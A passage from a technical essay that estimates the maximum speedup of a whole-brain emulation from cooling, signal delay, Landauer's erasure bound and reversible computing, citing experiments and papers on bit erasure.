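The reference emulation has a fixed amount of work to do at each speed, so making the machine larger spreads its heat without adding to it. Suppose it is a flat square panel of width L, cooled on one side. It produces P₀ × k watts, where P₀ is its power at k = 1, and can shed q × L². It must therefore have a width of at least

L = √(P₀k/q)

Signal delay sets a maximum width of ct/k, where t is the time a signal takes to cross the living brain. Both conditions can hold only if √(P₀k/q) is no greater than ct/k. Squaring both sides and solving for k gives

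k ≤ (ct)^(2/3) × (q/P₀)^(1/3)

With t = 10 milliseconds, ct is 3,000 kilometres. With q = 1 kilowatt per square centimetre (10⁷ watts per square metre) and P₀ = 20 watts, the highest possible k is about 1.7 million. The panel would be 1.8 metres wide and give off 33 megawatts. A brain's volume of hardware spread over this panel would form a layer 0.4 millimetres thick. In silicon, the heat could cross this layer with a temperature difference of about 16 degrees.

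This calculation is rough, but taking roots makes it less sensitive to errors in the inputs. A thousandfold change in q or P₀ changes k by only a factor of ten. The next table varies one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Highest k | Width | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (20 W, 10 ms, 1 kW/cm²) | 1.7 million | 1.8 m | 33 MW |
| Cooling of 200 W/cm² | 970,000 | 3.1 m | 19 MW |
| Cooling of 3,000 W/cm² | 2.4 million | 1.3 m | 48 MW |
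| Signals at half the speed of light | 1.0 million | 1.4 m | 21 MW |
| Crossing time of 1 ms | 360,000 | 0.8 m | 7 MW |
| 2 kW at k = 1 | 360,000 | 8.4 m | 710 MW |
| 12 MW at k = 1 | 20,000 | 150 m | 235 GW |

The last row uses the energy per synaptic event of the record simulation on Graphcore chips, about 600,000 times the brain's. Such a machine would need roughly half the electricity the United States uses on average. With today's hardware, the power supply would therefore constrain an emulation long before the joint limit did.

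The shape of the machine matters less. A sphere cooled over its whole surface could reach 2.4 million, because it has more surface for its width than a panel cooled on one side.

### Coolant inside the machine

The figure of 1 kilowatt per square centimetre is the rate at which heat passes from a chip into a coolant, while the joint limit concerns heat leaving through the outside of the whole machine. The two can differ because coolant running through the interior can absorb heat over a large internal area and carry it out through a few pipes. Earley's argument still applies in that case, but q becomes the amount of heat that the flowing coolant can carry out.

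Water that moves at one metre per second and is 50 degrees warmer than when it entered carries 21 kilowatts through each square centimetre of a pipe's cross-section. If the water entered through one face of the machine and left through outlets covering half of the opposite face, q could be about 10 kilowatts per square centimetre. Ao and Ramiere (2023), in *Through-chip microchannels for three-dimensional integrated circuits cooling*, simulated a similar design, in which water runs through a stack of chips in channels perpendicular to its layers. They found that it could handle more than 10 kilowatts per square centimetre, but warn that it may be difficult to manufacture.

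Ten times as much cooling would raise the joint limit from 1.7 million to only 3.6 million. The machine would be half as wide but would have to shed 71 megawatts. Better cooling brings small gains because raising k produces more heat and requires a smaller machine.

### The energy per event

The assumption that P₀ stays at 20 watts is more doubtful, and it probably makes the limit too high. *Brain Efficiency* puts the operating voltage of brain cells at about 0.07 volts. Charging the same capacitance to Rubin's 0.82 volts would take 137 times as much energy, which would raise P₀ to 2.7 kilowatts and lower the limit to about 320,000. A machine could run at a lower voltage, but its transistors would switch more slowly. Markov gives about 0.2 volts as the practical minimum supply voltage, which only simple circuits have reached.

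Longer wires would also use more energy. A metal wire's capacitance is proportional to its length, so if the machine is 18 times as wide as a brain, its wires take about 18 times as much energy per signal. Suppose all the energy goes into wires. Power is then P₀k × L/L₀, where L₀ is the brain's width of 0.1 metres, and the joint limit becomes

k ≤ √(ct × L₀ × q/P₀)

With the original figures, this comes to about 390,000, in a machine 7.7 metres wide. If the supply were also at 0.82 volts, k could be at most 33,000. Optical links would avoid much of this loss, since the energy needed to send light depends little on distance. *Brain Efficiency* describes them as far more efficient than wires over long distances but too bulky for the short connections that make up most of a chip.

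Some of the brain's 20 watts keeps its cells alive, which a machine would not need to do. Physics also doesn't require every operation to use as much energy as it does in a brain. The minimum energy for erasing a bit is much lower, and adiabatic circuits can save energy by running more slowly. If a machine needed only 0.02 watts at k = 1, the joint limit would be about 17 million, with the machine 18 centimetres wide.

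A digital emulation might not get that far, because the joint limit doesn't account for sequential depth. If each millisecond of brain activity takes 10,000 device steps in sequence, even the fastest circuits would reach only k = 67,000, however well the machine is cooled. Reaching a million would require analog circuits or much shorter calculations.

### How closely the parts must work together

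The joint limit also assumes that signals between distant parts of the machine must arrive as promptly as they do in a brain. A mind designed from scratch might need only one exchange between distant regions in each theta cycle of about 170 milliseconds. Allowing 170 milliseconds instead of 10 raises the joint limit to about 11 million, for a panel 4.6 metres wide that gives off 215 megawatts.

If distant parts hardly had to communicate, the designer could spread them out as far as cooling required, and heat would no longer limit how fast each part ran. However, tasks that involve many regions would take longer.

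## The least energy needed to erase a bit

The joint limit of about 1.7 million is based on the energy the brain uses per synaptic event. Thermodynamics sets a far lower minimum of about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat for each bit that a computer erases at room temperature.

In a 1949 lecture, the mathematician John von Neumann said that a computer must give off about this much heat in every elementary step. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that only the steps that lose information have to do so. Landauer's principle states that erasing one bit at temperature T releases heat of at least

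Q = k_B T ln 2

### A particle in a box

A box that contains a single gas particle and has a removable wall across the middle can store one bit. The bit is 0 if the particle is on the left and 1 if it is on the right. Erasing the bit means setting it to 0 by a procedure that works whichever side the particle starts on.

One such procedure begins with the removal of the wall, so that the particle can move through the whole box. A piston then slides in slowly from the right to the middle. Finally, the wall goes back in and the piston withdraws. The particle is now on the left, and nothing in the box shows which side it started on.

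Only the piston's inward stroke takes work. The particle keeps striking the piston, and its average pressure is k_B T/V, which is the ideal gas law for one particle in a volume V. Compressing this gas to half its volume takes

W = ∫ (k_B T/V) dV = k_B T ln 2

with the integral running from half the box to the whole. The box keeps the particle at temperature T, so its average energy is the same afterwards as before. All the work has therefore gone into the surroundings as heat.

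Landauer's more general argument uses entropy. Resetting a bit to 0 when it is equally likely to be 0 or 1 lowers its entropy from k_B ln 2 to zero. Total entropy cannot fall, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least k_B ln 2. At temperature T, this requires them to absorb at least k_B T ln 2 of heat.

At 300 kelvin the Landauer bound is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, or 0.018 electronvolts. Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*, say that modern computers use about a billion times more. Charging and discharging a single wire of one femtofarad at 0.82 volts, as in the earlier chip example, takes about 230,000 times the bound.

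The bound is proportional to temperature, but refrigerating the machine does not reduce the total energy needed. Even an ideal refrigerator has to do work to move heat from a cold machine to a warm room. For each bit erased, this work and the machine's own heat add up to k_B T ln 2, where T is the room's temperature.

### Which operations count as erasure

An operation loses information if its output does not determine its input. Resetting a bit to 0 is the simplest case. An AND gate also loses information, because it outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so an output of 0 does not determine the inputs. A NOT gate loses none. A XOR gate, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, loses none as long as the machine keeps one of the inputs (De Oliveira Junior, Brask and Chaves, 2025, *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon*). Copying a bit into blank memory loses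 no information, but copying it over old data erases that data.

The minimum heat depends on how much information disappears. Two random input bits contain 2 bits of information, but the output of an AND gate contains only 0.81, because it is 0 three quarters of the time. The gate therefore loses 1.19 bits and must release at least 0.82 k_B T of heat. Erasing predictable data can release less heat. A bit that is 1 only once in a thousand times contains about 0.011 bits of information, so a machine designed to exploit this could reset it while releasing about a hundredth of the usual minimum.

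If the machine has another record of the bit's value, it can reset the bit with no minimum energy loss. The *friendly guide* illustrates this with a particle in one of two valleys. An operator who knows the particle is in the wrong valley can push it over the hill and slow it down on the other side, recovering the energy of the push. Some loss is unavoidable only when the same procedure has to work for both starting positions. Reversible computing uses this fact to avoid erasure altogether.

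### What the bound allows

Suppose that the reference emulation erases 100 bits for each synaptic event. This figure is a guess, but a reasonable one for a digital machine. Adding a synapse's input to a neuron's voltage with 32-bit numbers takes about 160 simple logic gates, most of which lose around one bit if the machine discards their inputs. With 10¹⁵ events per second, the minimum power at k = 1 is

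10¹⁵ × 100 × 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 0.0003 W

The living brain uses about 70,000 times this minimum energy per event. At a speed-up of k = 10⁶, the minimum power is 290 watts, compared with 20 megawatts at the brain's energy per event. A brain-sized machine running at the minimum would have to shed only half a watt per square centimetre of surface.

If running the mind at normal speed took 0.0003 watts instead of 20, the maximum speedup allowed by heat and signal delay together would rise from 1.7 million to about 70 million. The machine would be about 4 centimetres wide and give off about 20 kilowatts of heat. A brain-sized machine could not run this fast, because signal delay would limit its speedup to 30 million. If the 4-centimetre machine were a cube, each of its 10¹⁵ synapses would have a space about 440 nanometres on a side, including wiring and cooling.

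The guess of 100 bits has only a modest effect on this result. If each event erased 1,000 bits, the limit would fall to about 3 × 10⁷. The bound also assumes infinitely slow erasure, which is a more serious problem because a mind at k = 7 × 10⁷ would have only about 15 picoseconds for each millisecond of brain activity.

### Why faster erasure costs more

A bit can be stored as the position of a bead in water. Moving the bead a distance d in time τ requires pulling it at a speed of d/τ against a drag of γd/τ, where γ measures the friction. The work is force times distance, or γd²/τ, so halving the time doubles the work. A bead half a micrometre wide needs about 1 k_B T of extra work to move 300 nanometres in a tenth of a second, and ten times as much to move that far in a hundredth of a second.

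For slow erasure, the minimum work therefore has the form

W = k_B T (ln 2 + B/τ)

where B is a time that depends on the device. It is similar to the time the bead would need to drift from one position to the other through random motion alone. Low friction and short distances make B smaller.

A fast emulation has to speed up its erasures. If τ shrinks as 1/k, the extra heat per bit grows as k. The machine also erases k times as many bits per second, so the extra heat per second grows as k².

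The minimum work also depends on the available controls. *Fast-erasure energy-cost lower bound and its first-order correction under restricted control* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies very fast erasure in devices dominated by friction, where k_B T ln 2 is only a small part of the total. It finds that the minimum work still grows as 1/τ. If the operator can only tilt the energy landscape and change its curvature, near-perfect erasure takes about twice as much work as with complete control. Unlike complete control, these simpler controls move the bead even when it is already on the correct side.

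### A quantum minimum

A bit that exchanges heat more readily with its surroundings settles faster, so erasing it quickly takes less energy. Rolandi and Perarnau-Llobet (2022), in *Finite-time Landauer principle beyond weak coupling*, show that no connection to the surroundings is strong enough to eliminate the extra energy that fast erasure requires. Their bit is a single energy level that either holds an electron or is empty, as in a quantum dot, a tiny structure that can trap single electrons. To erase it, an operator raises the level's energy until the electron has almost certainly moved to a nearby reservoir. The operator also strengthens the connection to the reservoir at first, then weakens it.

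Even when both controls follow the best possible path, the heat is at least

Q = k_B T (ln 2 + 2.579 × τ_Pl/τ), with τ_Pl = ħ/(k_B T)

Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, in joule-seconds, and k_B T is in joules. The Planckian time, τ_Pl = ħ/(k_B T), is therefore in seconds, and τ_Pl/τ has no units. At 300 kelvin the Planckian time is 0.025 picoseconds, and the extra energy equals the Landauer bound when the erasure takes about 0.095 picoseconds.

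That last figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the formula holds for slow erasure and omits terms that matter at such speeds. The factor 2.579 is specific to this model. Rolandi and Perarnau-Llobet argue that other devices would have a different factor but the same dependence on τ_Pl/τ.

In the reference emulation, the energy needed per erasure depends heavily on how many erasures must follow one another. At k = 7 × 10⁷, a single erasure lasting the whole 15 picoseconds would use less than 1% more energy than the Landauer bound. With 100 erasures in a row, each would have 0.15 picoseconds, and the formula gives an extra energy of about two thirds of the bound. Hanson's 10,000 consecutive device steps would leave 1.5 femtoseconds for each, which is far outside the formula's range. If each of those steps took 1.5 picoseconds instead, k could be at most 67,000, and the quantum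 correction would be only about 6%.

### Erasing a bit with a laser

In 2012, fifty years after Landauer's paper, Bérut and colleagues became the first to measure the heat from erasing a single bit, as Johnston (2012) reported in *Wiping data will cost you energy*. They used a laser to create two neighbouring traps for a tiny bead in liquid and tracked the bead as it moved between them. When they erased the bit slowly, the heat approached k_B T ln 2.

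Oikawa, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Experimentally achieving minimal dissipation via thermodynamically optimal transport*, went further by testing the minimum energy needed to erase a bit in a limited time. They scanned a laser rapidly back and forth to give the trap almost any shape, and filmed a silica bead half a micrometre wide at 4,000 frames per second. Their method comes from optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that began with the question of how to move a pile of sand with the least effort. The best plan moves each part of the pile at a steady speed and keeps the parts in the same order. In the experiment, the "pile" is the spread of the bead's possible positions.

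A preliminary test compared three ways of shifting the bead's average position by 300 nanometres while halving the spread. The optimal method matched the theoretical minimum energy to within measurement error. Moving and tightening the trap at a constant rate took more energy because the bead lagged behind. A third method followed the optimal path but changed speed partway. The extra energy it needed also grew as 1/τ but stayed above the minimum, so a 1/τ pattern alone does not prove that a procedure is optimal.

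The team then used the optimal method to erase a bit, repeating the process more than 5,000 times in each run. The bead ended on the correct side 98.4% of the time, and the work again matched the minimum within the error. Because of the failures, each attempt erased only 0.88 bits on average. When the researchers accepted more failures, the work fell, as theory predicts.

These results confirm the theory, but the device is far too slow and unreliable for a computer. The measured work also leaves out the energy used by the equipment that controls the bead. The laser delivered about 3 milliwatts to the sample, so in a tenth of a second it delivered about 10¹⁷ times the Landauer bound.

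### A springy memory

Low friction allows faster erasure with the same energy. In *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026) stored a bit in the position of a cantilever, a tiny flexible beam that vibrates in air 1,090 times per second. A feedback circuit applied electrical forces that made the beam behave as if it had two resting positions, separated by an energy barrier of 12.5 k_B T. After a disturbance, the beam took about two vibrations, or 2 milliseconds, to settle.

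When erasure lasted about a hundred times as long as this, a simple procedure came within 1% of the Landauer bound. When erasure was faster but still fairly slow, the energy needed followed the formula above, with B equal to 4.2 vibrations, or 3.9 milliseconds. The researchers obtained this value by fitting simulations of the simple procedure.

When erasure took less than the settling time, the simple procedure often failed, and the energy it used rose steeply. Barros and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on a simulation of the beam to find better procedures, then tested them on the real device in about 2,000 runs. The new procedures failed only 0.1% to 1% of the time, and the energy they used grew much more slowly as τ decreased.

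In slow erasure, heat leaves the beam during the operation, so the beam's temperature stays constant. Very fast erasure takes more work because the heat has no time to escape. Erasing a bit halves the range of states the beam can be in, and without heat loss this doubles the beam's effective temperature. The average energy of a vibrating beam is k_B T, so doubling its temperature takes k_B T of work, compared with k_B T ln 2 for slow erasure. The beam later releases that energy to its surroundings.

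Barros and colleagues combine this with the least friction that moving the beam could cause. They find that very fast erasure takes at least k_B T × (1 + 1.1/τ), where τ is the erasure's duration in vibrations. For an erasure lasting one vibration, this gives 2.1 k_B T, while extending the formula for slow erasure would give 4.9 k_B T. The learned procedures used a little more energy than the new minimum. Better procedures may exist, since the equipment could produce only a limited range of energy landscapes.

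The minimum energy still grows as 1/τ, but its coefficient is about a quarter of the one fitted to slow erasure. Halving the friction would halve the coefficient. A cantilever is no use to a fast mind, because even the lower formula gives an energy of about 70 million k_B T for a 15-picosecond erasure. A suitable device would need to be much smaller and lose much less energy to friction.

### A magnetic vortex in a superconductor

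Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026) studied a much smaller and faster candidate. A magnetic field can pass through some superconductors as vortices, tiny whirlpools of electric current that each carry a fixed amount of magnetic flux. Defects in the material hold a vortex in place. The researchers looked for pairs of neighbouring defects, some only a few nanometres apart, and represented a bit by which of the two held the vortex. Their sample was a strip of niobium 55 nanometres thick, at a temperature of 4.2 kelvin.

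An alternating current pushed the vortex back and forth while a magnetic sensor 300 nanometres above the strip recorded its motion. The heat was too small to measure with a thermometer, so the team calculated the work from how far the motion lagged behind the force. In the most efficient pair of defects, the work for a full cycle was as low as four times the Landauer bound under a strong drive. Under weak or slow driving, the work fell below the bound, but this did not violate Landauer's principle because the device was not erasing a stored bit. A weak force could not switch the vortex reliably, and a slow cycle gave the vortex time to hop between the defects at random.

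The experiment drove the bit steadily back and forth and never started from a random bit, so it did not measure an erasure. Fridman and colleagues simulated erasure on a computer. In their model, an erasure takes on average a quarter of the work of a fast full cycle. A cycle includes two hops between the defects, while an erasure needs one hop for half of all random bits and none for the rest, which are already in the desired state.

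At 150,000 operations per second, the simulated erasure used about five times the Landauer bound. The team also estimated that a vortex could switch in about 4 nanoseconds, which would allow 250 million operations per second at about ten times the bound. All these multiples are relative to the bound at 4.2 kelvin, which is about 70 times lower than at room temperature. An ideal refrigerator would use enough energy to cancel that saving, and real ones need much more.

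An emulation that needed 1,000 steps per second of brain time, with one 4-nanosecond operation per step, could reach a speedup of k = 250,000. If each step needed a hundred such operations in a row, it could reach only 2,500. In this case, the time taken by the operations would limit the speedup long before heat did.

### Does a reliable bit cost more?

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell estimates that a fast, reliable erasure takes about one electronvolt in practice, or 39 k_B T at room temperature. A stored bit must withstand thermal noise, so an energy barrier must separate its two states. The chance that noise carries a particle to an energy E is roughly e^(−E/k_B T), which is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ for a barrier of 40 k_B T. According to Cannell, the machine must lift the particle out of its well to erase the bit, and the energy it uses becomes heat when the particle falls into the other well.

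The opposing essay *time and energy costs to erase a bit* defends a much lower average cost. A machine does not have to lift the particle over the barrier if it can lower the barrier first. Suppose that the particle can then move freely between states 0 and 1, and that the machine slowly raises the energy of state 1 from zero to E. When this energy has reached x, the particle is in state 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(x/k_B T)). Raising the energy further takes work only if the particle is there, so the average work is

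W = ∫₀^E dx/(1 + e^(x/k_B T)) = k_B T [ln 2 − ln(1 + e^(−E/k_B T))]

For E = 40 k_B T, the error probability is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ and the average work is almost exactly k_B T ln 2. The machine does nearly all of this work while raising the energy of state 1 by the first few k_B T, because after that state 1 is almost always empty. It can then restore the barrier and lower the energy of state 1 again with almost no work. If it had raised the energy suddenly, the particle would have been in state 1 half the time, and the average work would have been 20 k_B T. The extra work therefore comes from raising the energy suddenly, and reliability alone does not require it.

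The calculation averages only the energy used over many erasures. Some erasures take more work than others, but almost every one leaves the bit at 0. This answers a critic's objection, in the discussion of *time and energy costs to erase a bit*, that an average over many erasures is not the energy needed for one reliable erasure. The average also determines how much heat a cooling system must remove, since the reference emulation erases 10¹⁷ bits for every second of mental activity.

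Moving the barrier in the slow procedure does not require erasing more bits, even though the barrier itself consists of particles. It would if the barrier's movement depended on the data, but the barrier and the energy levels follow the same schedule every time, so they hold no record that needs erasing. A spinning wheel with electric charges fixed to its rim could in principle control the barrier and energy levels. The wheel would need very little friction and would have to recover most of the energy it supplied to the bit, which is a demanding engineering problem.

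Today's computers do face a larger minimum, for a different reason. Their clock signals rise and fall in the same way, and so look the same forwards and backwards in time. Riechers, Boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Balancing Error and Dissipation in Computing*, show what follows from this symmetry. Under such a signal, any path that takes a bit from 1 to 0 could also run in reverse, from 0 to 1. The forward path is more likely only if it releases heat, and a path that releases heat Q is e^(Q/k_B T) times as likely as its reverse. To keep the chance of the unwanted change below ε, the machine must spend at least about

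k_B T ln(1/ε)

on each change from 1 to 0. For an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵, this is 35 k_B T. A bit that is already 0 needs no such work, so the average for random bits is 17 k_B T.

Any operation that does not restore the original state when performed twice requires the same extra energy. A NOT gate is exempt, but an operation that steps a memory through a cycle of three states is not, even though it loses no information. *Refining Landauer's Stack* (2020) confirms the result with detailed models of erasure. Control signals that differ when reversed in time could avoid the extra energy use, but this saves energy only if producing the signals takes no additional energy.

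The table shows how much this dispute affects the joint limit. Every row assumes 10¹⁷ erased bits per second at k = 1, cooling of 1 kilowatt per square centimetre and signals at the speed of light.

| Energy per erased bit | Power at k = 1 | Highest k | Width | Heat at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer bound (0.69 k_B T) | 0.0003 W | 68 million | 4 cm | 19 kW |
| Ten times the bound | 0.003 W | 32 million | 10 cm | 90 kW |
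| Symmetric clock, error rate 10⁻¹⁵ (17 k_B T) | 0.007 W | 23 million | 13 cm | 170 kW |
| Reliable erasure at 40 k_B T | 0.017 W | 18 million | 17 cm | 290 kW |
| One wire switching at 0.82 volts | 67 W | 1.1 million | 2.7 m | 74 MW |

Even if every erasure took 40 k_B T, the joint limit would be only about four times lower than at the Landauer bound. The dispute has a larger effect on the electricity needed, which differs by a factor of 58 for the same amount of thought. Neither side has an experiment that settles the dispute. Erasure failed in 1.6% of attempts with the bead and in at least 0.1% with the fast cantilever, while ordinary digital logic has to be many orders of magnitude more reliable. An emulation might tolerate more errors than other programs, since real synapses are also noisy, but lasting memories would need better protection.

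### Norton's objection

The philosopher of science John Norton questions whether anyone has properly proved Landauer's principle. In *Waiting for Landauer* (2011), he argues that the usual derivations confuse uncertainty about data with thermodynamic entropy. A particle confined to one half of the box by a wall does not have the entropy of a particle that can move through both halves, even if nobody knows which half it is in. In the derivation with the piston, entropy rises when the wall is removed. Norton sees this rise as a feature of the chosen procedure, so it does not show that every possible method of erasure must require the same energy.

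Part of the dispute is about using Landauer's principle to defend the second law of thermodynamics. In 1867 James Clerk Maxwell imagined a being that could violate this law by sorting fast and slow gas particles, creating a temperature difference without doing work. Many physicists now answer that this "demon" must eventually erase its records of the particles, and that the heat from erasure offsets the gain. Norton objects that this answer is circular if the proof of Landauer's principle already assumes the second law.

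The *friendly guide* retells a reply of Landauer's that does not depend on any claim about the entropy of unknown data. It concerns a particle that moves without friction under the laws of mechanics. If one sequence of forces could bring the particle to exactly the same final state from either of two starting positions, the same forces run backwards would have to take one state to two different places. The laws of mechanics do not allow this, so some trace of the starting position must remain outside the memory.

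De Oliveira Junior and colleagues also present a general proof by David Reeb and Michael Wolf. It assumes that the surroundings start in thermal equilibrium and uncorrelated with the memory, and that the two evolve together by the reversible laws of quantum mechanics, with nothing else involved. The heat released, divided by k_B T, then equals the information the memory loses (with one bit counting as ln 2) plus two quantities that can't be negative. One measures the correlations that form between the memory and its surroundings, and the other measures how far the surroundings move from equilibrium. Erasing a random bit therefore releases at least k_B T ln 2 of heat.

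This proof does not assume the second law, but a critic could still say that assuming thermal equilibrium and no initial correlations brings in much of what the law says. De Oliveira Junior and colleagues consider the lack of correlations essential and trace several reported violations of the principle to cases where correlations were present. Norton's distinction between uncertainty and entropy matters to the meaning of the result but has little effect on the heat budget of an emulation, because a machine that uses one fixed procedure on huge numbers of random bits is subject to the limit on average.

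Norton also argues that physicists selectively ignore thermal fluctuations. Their idealised procedures assume that a piston or barrier moves slowly and smoothly, but at the molecular scale, noise would disturb the piston as well as the particle. He calculates that forcing such steps to finish reliably creates more entropy than Landauer's principle requires. The experiments on single bits do not refute this, because their results exclude the energy used by the large control equipment. Sharing one large control mechanism among many bits, as a whole chip shares a single clock, might keep the energy used per bit low. If each bit needed its own molecular machinery, Norton's calculation would imply a minimum energy above k_B T ln 2 and a lower maximum speed.

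## Reversible computing

A computer can give off less heat than the Landauer bound if it never erases information, so each step's output must determine its input. It still produces heat by running quickly and correcting errors, but this heat decreases as the machine slows down. Reversible computing could therefore run slow minds on very little energy, but it would help much less with a mind running at top speed.

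### A gate that loses nothing

The computer scientist Tommaso Toffoli designed a gate that can compute AND without losing information. It has three inputs and three outputs. The first two bits, a and b, pass through unchanged, and the gate flips the third bit, c, only if a and b are both 1.

| Inputs a, b | Outputs if c = 0 | Outputs if c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
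| 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |

The gate's eight possible output combinations all differ, so each one determines its inputs. If c starts at 0, the third output bit is a AND b. If c starts at 1, the third output bit is the opposite of a AND b, a function from which engineers can build any logic circuit. Applying the gate again undoes any flip of c and restores the original inputs.

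A gate only has to be reversible for the inputs that actually occur, as Frank and Shukla (2022) explain in *Exploring Fundamental Dissipation Limits of Reversible Computing Technologies from Non-equilibrium Quantum Thermodynamics*. For example, copying into memory is reversible if the memory is always blank beforehand.

The Toffoli gate uses up a blank bit and keeps both of its inputs, so a circuit with a million such gates can leave a million unwanted bits. Erasing them would release the heat that the gates had avoided.

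### Compute, copy, undo

In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett found a way to clear up these leftovers without erasing them. To add 3 and 5, the machine first computes 8 with reversible gates, leaving intermediate results such as carried digits in memory. It then copies the 8 into blank cells. Finally it runs the addition backwards, which returns the cells holding the intermediate results to blank. The memory now holds only 3, 5 and 8.

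The method takes about twice as many steps as the original calculation, plus the copying. The extra memory is a bigger drawback than the extra steps, because the machine has to keep a record of every step until it starts running in reverse. Condon, Doty and colleagues (2026) write in *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* that a calculation of t steps can need extra memory in proportion to t.

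For the reference emulation, with 100 bits lost at each of 10¹⁵ synaptic events, this record would grow by 10¹⁷ bits, or 12.5 million gigabytes, for every second of mental activity. Storing all the synapses would take only 7 million gigabytes, at the 7 bytes per synapse used in the record-setting simulation on Graphcore chips. At k = 10⁶, the record would fill another 7 million gigabytes every 0.6 microseconds.

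In 1989, Bennett published a method that needs less memory. The machine divides the calculation into segments and stores its complete state only at certain points. To get from state 0 to state 2, it computes state 1, uses that to compute state 2, and then removes state 1 by running the first segment backwards, so it runs three segments to advance by two. It can then treat each pair as one longer segment and repeat the procedure. With ten levels of this, the machine advances 1,024 segments while storing only about a dozen states, but it has to run 59,049 segments. That is 58 times as many as an ordinary computer, so a mind on such a machine could be up to 58 times slower.

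Nobody knows whether a general method could keep both time and memory close to those of an ordinary computer. Condon and colleagues report that the best methods so far substantially increase at least one. Clever design can reduce the overhead for particular tasks. Quantum computers face the same problem, because their circuits have to be reversible and temporary values occupy memory until the circuit undoes them. In *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (2026), Gu, Kemeny and colleagues had language models propose circuits while a separate program checked and scored them. In seven of eight tasks, the best designs needed both fewer Toffoli gates and less quantum memory than any previous circuit.

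### What a mind has to erase

An emulation could keep a shorter record by computing one millisecond of brain activity, copying the new state of every neuron, and then immediately undoing the arithmetic. Spare circuits could undo one step while the main circuits began the next, so the extra work would mostly take more hardware and energy and would not have to halve k.

The old state of each neuron would then remain in memory. Condon and colleagues explain that Bennett's method leaves a calculation's input alongside its output, and that a machine can remove the input efficiently only if the input is easy to compute from the output. Most neuron models don't meet this condition, because a simulated neuron's voltage returns to the same resting value after firing from anywhere above the threshold, and rounding merges slightly different values. *Thermodynamic costs of Turing Machines* (2019) likewise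 warns that a reversible machine avoids heat only until the extra information it has stored must be cleared.

Erasing this information takes fairly little energy. If the machine erases a 32-bit voltage for each of 86 billion neurons 1,000 times per second of mental activity, it erases 2.8 × 10¹⁵ bits in that second, about 1/36 of the original 10¹⁷. The minimum heat is 8 microwatts at k = 1 and 8 watts at k = 10⁶. If each synaptic event also overwrote three bits of the synapse's stored strength, the total would roughly double.

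A mind also takes in information from outside and forgets most of it. *Reversibility and Adiabatic Computation* measures a calculation's irreversibility by adding the number of extra bits it needs at the start to the number of unwanted bits that must be erased at the end. Even if the senses delivered a hundred million bits per second and the mind forgot them all, erasing them would release less than a trillionth of a watt at k = 1. Sensing and forgetting therefore make a perfectly reversible mind impossible in practice, but they would hardly affect its total heat output.

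The energy used to erase a bit can sometimes be recovered. Condon and colleagues point out that if a piston slowly compresses a one-particle gas into half its box, letting the gas slowly expand again recovers the work. Erasing too fast, or with gates that are badly matched to their data, produces extra heat that cannot be recovered. Their analysis of circuits that combine many random bits with AND gates shows that this loss can also depend on sequential depth. In a chain, where each gate adds one new bit to the previous result, the loss stays below a fixed amount however many bits are combined. In a tree, which combines the bits in pairs and finishes much sooner, the loss grows in proportion to the number of bits. A fast mind needs shallow circuits like the tree, so it may have to waste more energy than a slow one.

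### Why it still gives off heat

In 1982 Toffoli and Edward Fredkin described a computer in which perfectly elastic billiard balls carry out the logic by colliding. In theory it would use no energy, because the balls would leave with all the energy they brought in. But Bennett showed that it would be extremely sensitive to disturbances. Earley (2022) recounts in *A Universal Constraint on Computational Rates in Physical Systems* that even the changing gravity of turbulent gas in the atmospheres of nearby stars would scramble the balls' motion within about a hundred collisions.

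Frank and Shukla describe a project at Sandia National Laboratories that tries to keep small timing errors from growing exponentially. It sends pulses through superconducting circuits at clearly separate times, so the pulses never meet and the errors add up gradually. The circuits still have to correct the timing now and then, which takes energy.

Most reversible circuits instead control every step by changing voltages gradually, which is called adiabatic operation. To charge a wire of capacitance C to voltage V in τ seconds, a circuit has to supply a steady current of CV/τ. If the current flows through a resistance R, the heat it produces is

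(CV/τ)² × R × τ = CV² × RC/τ

This formula holds when τ is much longer than RC, which is roughly the time the wire takes to respond to a sudden change. A wire with a capacitance of one femtofarad and a resistance of 10,000 ohms has an RC of 10 picoseconds. Switching it suddenly turns half of CV² into heat, but switching it over a nanosecond turns only 1% of CV² into heat, which is 50 times less.

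In a reversible chip, energy per step is proportional to speed. Power is energy per step times steps per second, so it grows as the square of the speed, and halving the clock rate cuts it to a quarter. Two chips at half speed can therefore do the work of one chip at full speed using half the power, as Earley explained to FirstPrinciples.

The same rule applies to a reversible computer the size of a molecule, in which heat moves the calculation randomly forwards and backwards. With no driving force, it needs about t² moves to advance t steps. Bennett suggested dissipating a small energy ε per step to make forward moves slightly more likely. If the machine makes Γ moves per second, counting both directions, it advances by about Γε/(2k_B T) steps per second, so doubling its speed requires doubling ε.

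Slowing down eventually stops saving energy, because transistors leak current for longer during a slower step. If a step takes time τ, the switching loss is a/τ and the leakage loss is b × τ, where a and b depend on the circuit. Their sum reaches its minimum of 2√(ab) when τ = √(a/b), so reducing the leakage a hundredfold lowers the minimum loss only tenfold. Frank and Shukla recommend thicker insulating layers in the transistors and operation at about 4 kelvin, where one important type of leakage is much smaller.

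Frank and Shukla report simulations of a reversible superconducting circuit, designed at Yokohama National University, that used less than k_B T ln 2 of energy per operation, even with T at 4 kelvin. It ran at about 10 million operations per second, which is slow for a fast mind. If each millisecond of brain activity took 100 such operations in a row, the speedup k could not exceed 100.

### Earley's limit

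Earley, a mathematician who co-founded the chip company Vaire, set out to prove that this link between heat and speed applies to every reversible computer in contact with warm surroundings. The proof starts from the errors that occur when random disturbances occasionally knock the machine out of its correct state. If the machine does not correct these errors regularly, they accumulate until the results are worthless. Each error makes the machine's state less certain, and correcting it has to move that uncertainty into the surroundings as heat.

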